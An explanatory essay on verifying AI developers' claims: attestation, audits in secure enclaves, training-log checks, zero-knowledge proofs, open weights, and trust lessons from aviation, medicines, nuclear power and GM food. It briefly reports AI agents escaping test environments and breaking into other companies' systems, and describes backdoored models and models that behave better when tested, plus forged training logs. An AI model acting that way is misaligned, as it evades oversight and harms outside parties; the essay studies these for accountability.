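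Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone, has used this approach since 2024. Apple publishes the software that runs on its servers and lists the fingerprint of each version in a public log. The phone sends a request only to a server that proves it is running a listed version. Outside researchers can study the published software for ways it might keep or leak people's data.

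Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, so someone who suspects it of fraud still has to trust Apple's hardware. But fraud would be riskier than under an ordinary privacy policy, because Apple would have to either publish the dishonest software where researchers could find it or sabotage its own chips. Apple's promises about the system concern privacy, and a server can keep data private and still give a wrong answer.

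Secure hardware could also protect both sides during an audit. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that the developer load its model into an enclave and the auditor load her test questions. The enclave then runs the test, signs the result and publishes it in a register that users can consult. The weights stay hidden from the auditor, and the developer can't train future models on the questions because it never sees them. The researchers built a prototype and ran common tests on Llama 3.1.

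### Records of training

A commitment fixes what a model is, but doesn't show how the developer made it. An outsider may want to know whether the training data included private medical records, or whether the developer used more computing power than it reported. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains that she can't just repeat the training to check, because that would cost as much as the original run and the developer would have to hand over its data.

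*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed checking only parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and records which data it used between them. A checker takes one checkpoint, repeats the training on the recorded data, and compares her result with the next checkpoint. A step passes if

distance between (recorded next checkpoint) and (recalculated next checkpoint) ≤ ε

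where ε is a small allowance, needed because the same training on different chips gives slightly different results.

Suppose a training log has 1,000 steps and the developer faked ten of them. An auditor who repeats 50 steps chosen at random, at 5% of the cost of the whole run, has about a 40% chance of finding at least one fake. For a 95% chance, she would have to repeat about a quarter of the training. Repeating that much is cheap for a small model, but for a frontier model it would cost far more than the several million dollars a year estimated for the most thorough audits.

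The log can also be false even if every step passes. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how to replace some of the data in a log with other data that would have changed the model in almost the same way. The checker's result stays within the allowance, but the log lists data that the developer didn't use. A smaller allowance would make this harder, but the checker would also reject accurate logs more often.

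Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) found in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a model briefly does unusually well on examples it has just seen, so a checker can test whether a checkpoint shows this effect for the data in the log. They also have the developer commit to the random numbers used in training before it starts. This matters because one kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues described depends on tampering with those numbers. A developer could still rig the numbers before committing to them, so an outsider should help to pick them. Choi and colleagues report that their methods caught every attack on training logs known at the time, though new attacks might evade them.

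A developer could instead try to give a zero-knowledge proof of the whole training run, but producing one can be very slow. Training repeats a more complicated version of the model's calculation a huge number of times, and a full proof has to cover every repetition. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model that is tiny by today's standards. At that rate, proving a million steps would take about 28 years.

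Liang and colleagues suggest proving a test result instead. The developer commits to the finished model before the auditor chooses the questions, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves the model's score without revealing its weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, though a complete proof would take longer. The auditor learns only the score. She can't look inside the model, retrain it or read the company's records, which are some of the best reasons for having an audit.

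### Publishing the model

A developer can avoid much of this machinery by publishing the model. With open weights, anyone can download the trained model and run it. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and training records. The best-known examples are the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit.

| What the developer publishes | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
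| Weights | Any test, as often as they like, on a version that nobody can quietly change; the model's internal activity; whether brief retraining brings out hidden abilities |
| Training data as well | Whether it contains test questions, private information or copyrighted work; where a false answer may have come from |
| Code, logs and checkpoints as well | Whether repeating part of the training gives the recorded result |

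Training data is especially useful because so few companies provide it. With OLMo, a researcher can search it for test questions herself.

A researcher needs a powerful computer to check an open model, however. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues urged governments to pay for more computing power at universities, partly so that academics with no financial stake could check companies' claims. Even when a model is open, people can read every document it learned from and still not know what it will do with an unusual request.

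The main objection to open weights is that they also help people who want to misuse the model:

1. A developer that runs its model as a service can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious patterns and ban accounts.
2. Someone with the weights can run the model privately, where the developer sees nothing, and can retrain it to stop refusing.
3. Once people have copied the weights, the developer can't take them back, even if it later discovers a serious danger.
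4. So if a model could give substantial help to someone planning mass harm, publishing it creates a permanent risk that no later safeguard can remove.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth depends on what the model can do and on what is already available. Withholding a small research model protects nobody if people can already download a more capable one. But misuse of the most capable models could do enormous damage, and tests often can't establish in advance how much help a model would give. Developers could give selected auditors much of the same access without publishing the weights, although the public would then have to trust the auditors. The objection is also weaker against publishing information about the training data, which most developers also keep secret.

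Open weights don't show what a particular service runs. A company that hosts an open model could still use a compressed copy. Checking is easier, though, because anyone can calculate the commitment from the public weights and compare it with the one in the company's proofs.

### From an audit to a user's screen

Return to the woman who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together. Suppose an auditor has examined the model and judged it good enough for such questions. The auditor could connect her report to the woman's chatbot like this:

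1. Before the audit, the developer publishes a commitment to the model, including the hidden instructions that it adds to every conversation.
2. The auditor confirms that the model she is testing matches the commitment, chooses her questions and does her tests.
3. She signs a report that includes the commitment.
4. The woman's app sends her question with a random number, so that the service can't send back an old reply and its proof.
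5. The service returns an answer with a zero-knowledge proof, or with a signed record from a secure chip.
6. The app checks that the proof is valid and that its commitment is the one in the auditor's report.

If the check succeeds, the woman knows that the audited model produced her answer. This defeats what Anchuri and colleagues call "fairwashing", in which a company shows auditors an unbiased model and gives its users a biased one. Whenever the developer changes the model or its instructions, the commitment changes too, and the old report no longer applies. This prevents developers from using an old audit to advertise a new model, though it would inconvenience those that update their models every few weeks.

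A proof that a service runs the audited model is more valuable to a person who was more suspicious beforehand. In the earlier example, a strict check raised a person's estimate that a model was safe from 50% to 83% (82.6% before rounding). Suppose that without a proof she thinks there is a 90% chance that the service runs the audited model, and a 50% chance that any other model it might run is safe. Her estimate for the service is then 0.9 × 82.6% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 79%, and a proof raises it to 83%. If she thought there was only a 50% chance that the service ran the audited model, the proof would raise her estimate from about 66% to 83%. The proof can't raise it above 83% in either case, because the other 17% is doubt about the audit.

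A proof that the right model ran doesn't show that the model is safe. If the model gives dangerous advice about a pair of medicines, the proof confirms only that the model computed that advice correctly from its weights. A model with a backdoor would pass too, since the backdoor is part of the weights. A model that recognises tests and behaves better during them would also pass, because the auditor tested the same model that the woman uses.

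There is no obvious way to extend the proof to safety itself, either. A mathematical proof needs a precise statement, such as "this model scored 97% on these 500 questions", and nobody has precisely defined what it means for a chatbot to be safe. Brundage and colleagues saw this as a general tension, because the properties people care about most tend to be the broadest and hardest to verify. Proofs also concern calculations that have already happened, so they can't show that a company will keep a promise to pause next year, the kind of promise that developers have withdrawn.

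Few users would look at a proof. They would see a green tick in an app, and if the developer wrote the app, they would be trusting the developer again. Someone independent has to write the checking software, and someone has to act when a check fails. Brundage and colleagues warned that consumers may not demand proof even when it is available, and that people harmed by AI often lack the power to make a company change after its claim proves false. They concluded that regulation would have to require developers to provide evidence for their important claims, and restrict the use of AI where the means of ensuring responsible development are inadequate.

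## How other industries earned or lost trust

Most people fly and take medicines even though they can't inspect a jet engine or test a drug themselves. Nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) food companies also needed the public to depend on something it couldn't check, but they had less success. These histories are weak evidence about AI because four industries are a tiny sample, they differ from AI in many ways, and nobody knows what would have happened without the reforms of the 1970s. They are still useful because they cover decades, while most experiments on trust in AI lasted minutes.

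### Aviation

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop near Washington. Everyone on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American crashes, found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

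The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, funded a confidential reporting system that opened in 1976. It asked NASA to run the system because NASA doesn't punish pilots. A pilot, mechanic or controller reports something that went wrong or nearly did, and a specialist removes anything that could identify the sender. NASA then warns whoever can fix the problem. The FAA can't use the report to punish the sender, unless it concerns an accident or a crime (NASA, 2016). The system has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued about 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports.

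Crash investigators also separate learning from blame. The Safety Board can recommend changes but can't fine anyone, and its findings on the cause of a crash aren't admissible in lawsuits for damages. However, AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* describes the airline industry's concern about widespread delays in finishing investigations.

The worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to MIT News. Engines, radar and warning equipment improved over the same period, so nobody can say how much of this 39-fold fall came from reporting. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented unknowable. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, still counted 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, in 38.7 million flights in 2025.

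Most Americans think flying is safe, but their opinions only loosely match the actual risk. In February 2025, shortly after a fatal collision near Washington, 64% called it safe, down from 71% a year earlier, according to Tampa Bay 28 (2025). About as many people called driving safe in AP-NORC's *Most continue to view air travel as a safe mode of transportation* (2025), although it kills far more people per mile. Confidence in federal agencies to keep flying safe fell from 62% to 55%, a drop that came from Democrats after a Republican became president.

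### Medicines

Until 1962, an American company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't object within 60 days. The company had to show that the drug was safe, but not that it worked. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because the company's safety evidence was mostly anecdotal. Elsewhere, the drug caused more than 10,000 birth defects, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The company had meanwhile supplied it to 1,200 American doctors without the FDA's knowledge. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* links the drug to birth defects in 17 American babies.

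Congress then unanimously passed a law requiring companies to prove a drug's effectiveness in well-controlled studies and wait for approval before selling it. They also had to report serious side effects afterwards and submit to factory inspections. Kelsey had stopped thalidomide under the old law, so the episode supports both giving an official the power to refuse approval and demanding better proof.

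The law also made the FDA re-examine drugs it had approved since 1938. By 1984 it had found about 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective. The new rules didn't prevent every disaster. The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks.

Americans take medicines from companies they dislike. Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings* (August 2025) found that about six in ten viewed the pharmaceutical industry negatively. People can rely on a doctor and a regulator instead, but trust in a regulator can fall. Confidence in the FDA as a source of health information fell from 73% in September 2024 to 59% in August 2026, while confidence in people's own doctors and nurses stayed near 87% (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). The agency's leaders changed during those two years, but drugmakers still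 had to prove that their drugs were effective.

### Nuclear power

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. It released little radiation, and studies have found no clear effect on people's health. Later that year, the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each plant and reports the results to the chief executive of the company that runs it. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) argues that this worked because an accident at one plant could ruin all the companies. But peer inspection was more effective when the government's regulator could also shut a plant down. Managers at the Peach Bottom plant resisted the institute's criticism for years, until the regulator shut the plant in 1987 after finding that operators had slept on duty.

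Common estimates put deaths per unit of electricity hundreds of times lower for nuclear power than for coal, even when they include Chernobyl and Fukushima. Germany still closed its reactors, the last of them in 2023. It had legislated a nuclear exit in 2002 and postponed it in 2010, then reversed the postponement after the Fukushima accident in 2011. IPS Journal attributes the closures to public opposition after Fukushima, although the first exit law predates the accident.

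In the United States, opposition to building a nuclear plant nearby fell from 63% in 2001 to 53% in 2026, according to Gallup (2026). Gallup didn't ask the question between 2007 and 2026, so these figures can't show how Fukushima affected opinion. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* (March 2025) reported higher support, 61%, for nuclear energy in general. People seem to accept a technology more readily when it isn't near their homes.

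More Americans object to living near an AI data centre than near a nuclear reactor. Gallup asked about both in parallel wording in March 2026, and 71% opposed a data centre (*Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Opponents mainly complained about water, electricity and pollution, and only a minority gave reasons related to AI itself.

### Genetically modified food

Farmers began planting genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale in 1996. Most of these crops could survive weedkiller or resist insects. American companies voluntarily consulted the FDA about safety, while the European Union came to require approval and labels. In 2016, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no good evidence that GM foods were riskier to eat than other foods.

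Many people still don't believe that genetically modified (GM) food is safe. According to WSHU (2015), 88% of scientists in a large American association considered it safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. Pew Research Center's *Many publics around world doubt safety of genetically modified foods* (2020) found that across 20 countries and territories, a median of 48% called it unsafe, 13% called it safe and 37% said they didn't know enough. IPS Journal reports that the share of Americans who considered it safe fell from 37% in 2014 to 27% in 2020, though much of that fall may be due to the "don't know enough" option in the later survey.

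Ignorance explains part of the distrust of GM food. Pew Research Center's *Americans, Politics and Science Issues* found that 48% of people who knew more about science called GM food safe, compared with 26% of those who knew less. But even the more knowledgeable group was evenly split, and 67% of all adults thought scientists didn't clearly understand the health effects of GM food.

### Who benefits, and who has a say

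Companies have used genetically modified bacteria to make insulin since 1982, with little public protest. The technique is related to those used for GM food, but diabetics can see what they gain from insulin. In *GM Foods and the Misperception of Risk Perception* (2004), George Gaskell and colleagues argued that many Europeans rejected GM food because they saw no benefit in it, rather than because they thought it dangerous. In 2001, Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues reported similar doubts from 55 focus groups in five European countries. People asked questions that more safety tests wouldn't have answered: who would benefit from GM crops, who had decided to develop them and who would be responsible if something went wrong.

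Decisions about nuclear waste suggest that having a say matters too. Finnish law lets a municipality veto a nuclear facility, and in 2000 the council of Eurajoki voted 20 to 7 to accept a permanent waste repository. In the United States, Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada in 1987 and overrode the state's objection in 2002, but the repository has never opened. The power to refuse may have made Eurajoki more willing to accept the repository. But Eurajoki already had two reactors and tax revenue from them, while Nevada had neither.

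These cases suggest that evidence of safety was not enough to earn trust where people thought the benefits went to others or felt they had no say. The pattern doesn't always hold, since American opposition to local nuclear plants fell without neighbours gaining a veto, perhaps because people worried more about the climate or the supply of electricity.

| Technology | Who gains most visibly | Can one person refuse it? |
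|---|---|---|
| Flying | The passenger | Usually |
| Medicines | The patient | Usually |
| Nuclear power | Electricity users, most of whom live elsewhere | Only by moving away from the plant |
| GM food | Farmers and seed companies | Only if it is labelled |
| Chatbots | The user and the developer | Usually |
| AI that screens job applicants | The employer and the developer | Rarely |

The last two rows suggest that one foundation model could follow the path of medicines in one use and of GM food in another.

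### What verification leaves out

A good enough check can uncover facts like those Enron and Volkswagen hid, but it can't settle a conflict of interest that is in plain view. If a health insurer instructs a chatbot to steer patients towards cheaper treatments, an audit could confirm that the chatbot follows its instructions, and a cryptographic proof could confirm that the audited model gave every answer. Neither would address a patient's objection to the instructions themselves. Similarly, 5% of Americans told Quinnipiac that organisations representing their interests lead AI development, and that share wouldn't necessarily rise much if every developer passed its audits.

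A developer with perfect knowledge of a risk may still choose to impose it on others. Suppose that releasing a model now instead of in three months earns the developer an extra $50 million, and that waiting would remove a 1% chance of an accident costing other people $10 billion. (These figures are invented.) Releasing now is profitable if

extra profit > share of the harm the developer pays × chance of the accident × size of the harm

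The expected harm is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. A developer that pays for all of it is better off waiting, but one that pays for 20% expects to lose only $20 million, so it is better off releasing the model. A more accurate audit wouldn't change that decision, but a different rule about who pays would, and so would an official with the power to delay the release.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't require developers to get an agency's approval before releasing a model. Developers of general-purpose models don't need approval in the European Union either, but the European Commission can demand that they restrict or withdraw a model.

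### Liability and insurance

Under negligence rules, a company has to pay for harm it caused only if the victim shows that it was careless, while strict liability makes it pay even if it was careful. Someone harmed by a foundation model may struggle to prove carelessness, because the company holds the evidence and even its engineers may not know why the model failed. The EU's revised product liability directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, covers software and doesn't require proof of carelessness. Victims still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can presume either if it would be excessively difficult to prove.

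Liability can also be too heavy. In the 1980s, lawsuits over childhood vaccines drove several American manufacturers out of the market and threatened the supply. In 1986, Congress moved most claims to a fund that compensates injured children without proof of fault. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, pays for the fund. In 1993, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that American manufacturers spent more on research as liability costs rose, except where those costs were very high.

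Even strict liability doesn't deter a company that can't pay. A developer with $2 billion can cover only 20% of a $10 billion accident, so it would face the same temptation to release the model as in the example above. Requiring insurance by law can reduce this problem, and the United States has done this for nuclear power since 1957. An operator buys about $500 million of cover for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the rest, up to about $160 million per reactor. Each company therefore has a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety, which AI developers currently lack. The total of about $16 billion would have covered the roughly $71 million that insurers paid after Three Mile Island, but not Fukushima, where compensation has run to tens of billions of dollars.

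Insurers can charge careful customers less only if they can tell who is careful. They have centuries of data on fires but none on catastrophes caused by foundation models. In late 2025, several American insurers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI claims from some business policies. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do little to make their customers safer, even for familiar risks. Compulsory insurance would therefore do more to ensure that victims get paid than to help developers prevent accidents.

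### Reporting incidents

Aviation's reporting system is broader than those AI laws now require, because it also collects near misses and lets individuals report them without asking their employers. If an engineer sees an AI agent leave a test environment but stop before doing any harm, her company may not have to report it. She may also fear for her job, as some OpenAI staff reportedly did after the dismissals in October.

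A shared system might have helped in 2026. Google's agents entered other companies' computers in May, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If Google had noticed at the time and told its rivals, OpenAI could have checked its own test environments for the same weakness. The members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share some information about threats and vulnerabilities, but only with one another, so the public can't judge how well this works.

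Copying aviation's incident reporting may not be enough. Hospitals in many countries set up reporting systems modelled on aviation's, but Carl Macrae argued in *The Problem with Incident Reporting* (2016) that they collected too many reports and investigated too few. Pilots also have an unusually strong reason to report hazards, since a crash can kill them as well as their passengers.

### Public participation

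Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023, it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to find out what would happen if members of the public wrote one. The experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, went like this:

1. About 1,000 Americans voted online on principles that other participants had proposed, or added their own. They produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes.
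2. The researchers kept the statements that had broad support, merged similar ones and reworded them for training.
3. They trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, then compared the two.

The two constitutions overlapped by about half. The models trained on them did equally well on language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's version showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. This is good evidence that public input needn't make a model worse. But participants had little power, because Anthropic chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on being accessible to people with disabilities.

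OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge its models' answers, compared their views with its own rules for how models should behave, and changed some of the rules. Both projects let people influence how a model talks, but not whether a company should build or release it. The European focus groups' questions had been closer to the second issue. Neither company showed that people who hadn't taken part trusted it more afterwards.

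Consulting people can also reveal or harden their opposition. In 2003, the British government sponsored a national debate called *GM Nation?*, and nearly 37,000 people returned questionnaires. Of these, 85% thought GM crops would benefit producers rather than ordinary people. Because the respondents had chosen to take part, the organisers also recruited 77 people who hadn't. This group generally became more doubtful about GM crops as they learned more. A developer that asks the public whether to release a model has to be willing to accept that people may oppose it.

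### The cost of strict rules

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had cut the number of new medicines by more than half without making them noticeably more effective. Patients can die waiting for a useful drug as well as from taking a bad one, but deaths from waiting seldom appear in the news. Peltzman's critics replied that the decline had begun before the law and that research also became less productive in Britain, though less sharply. The FDA's later review also suggests that many of the drugs introduced under the old rules had little value. Regulation probably caused some of the decline, and a slow approval process for foundation models could likewise delay useful ones.

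Rules can also protect large firms from small ones, because both face similar legal costs. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg reported in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. The market for those suppliers became more concentrated, and Google gained share. For AI, the effect depends largely on who has to comply. Brundage and colleagues' most basic audit would cost at most $600,000, which is about 0.1% of annual revenue for a developer earning $500 million but could bankrupt a company of ten people. Exempting small firms reduces the problem, provided that none of them can build a dangerous model cheaply.

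Strict rules don't guarantee trust either. The EU has regulated GM crops far more tightly than the United States, and EU farmers grow hardly any, yet 62% of Italians told Pew that GM food is unsafe. But public opposition may still delay companies that avoid regulation, as those trying to build data centres are discovering. Legislators can limit the burden of regulation by demanding the most proof for uses that people can't refuse and models that could do the most harm. That would leave developers freer to experiment where users can see the benefit and stop using the product if they don't like it.
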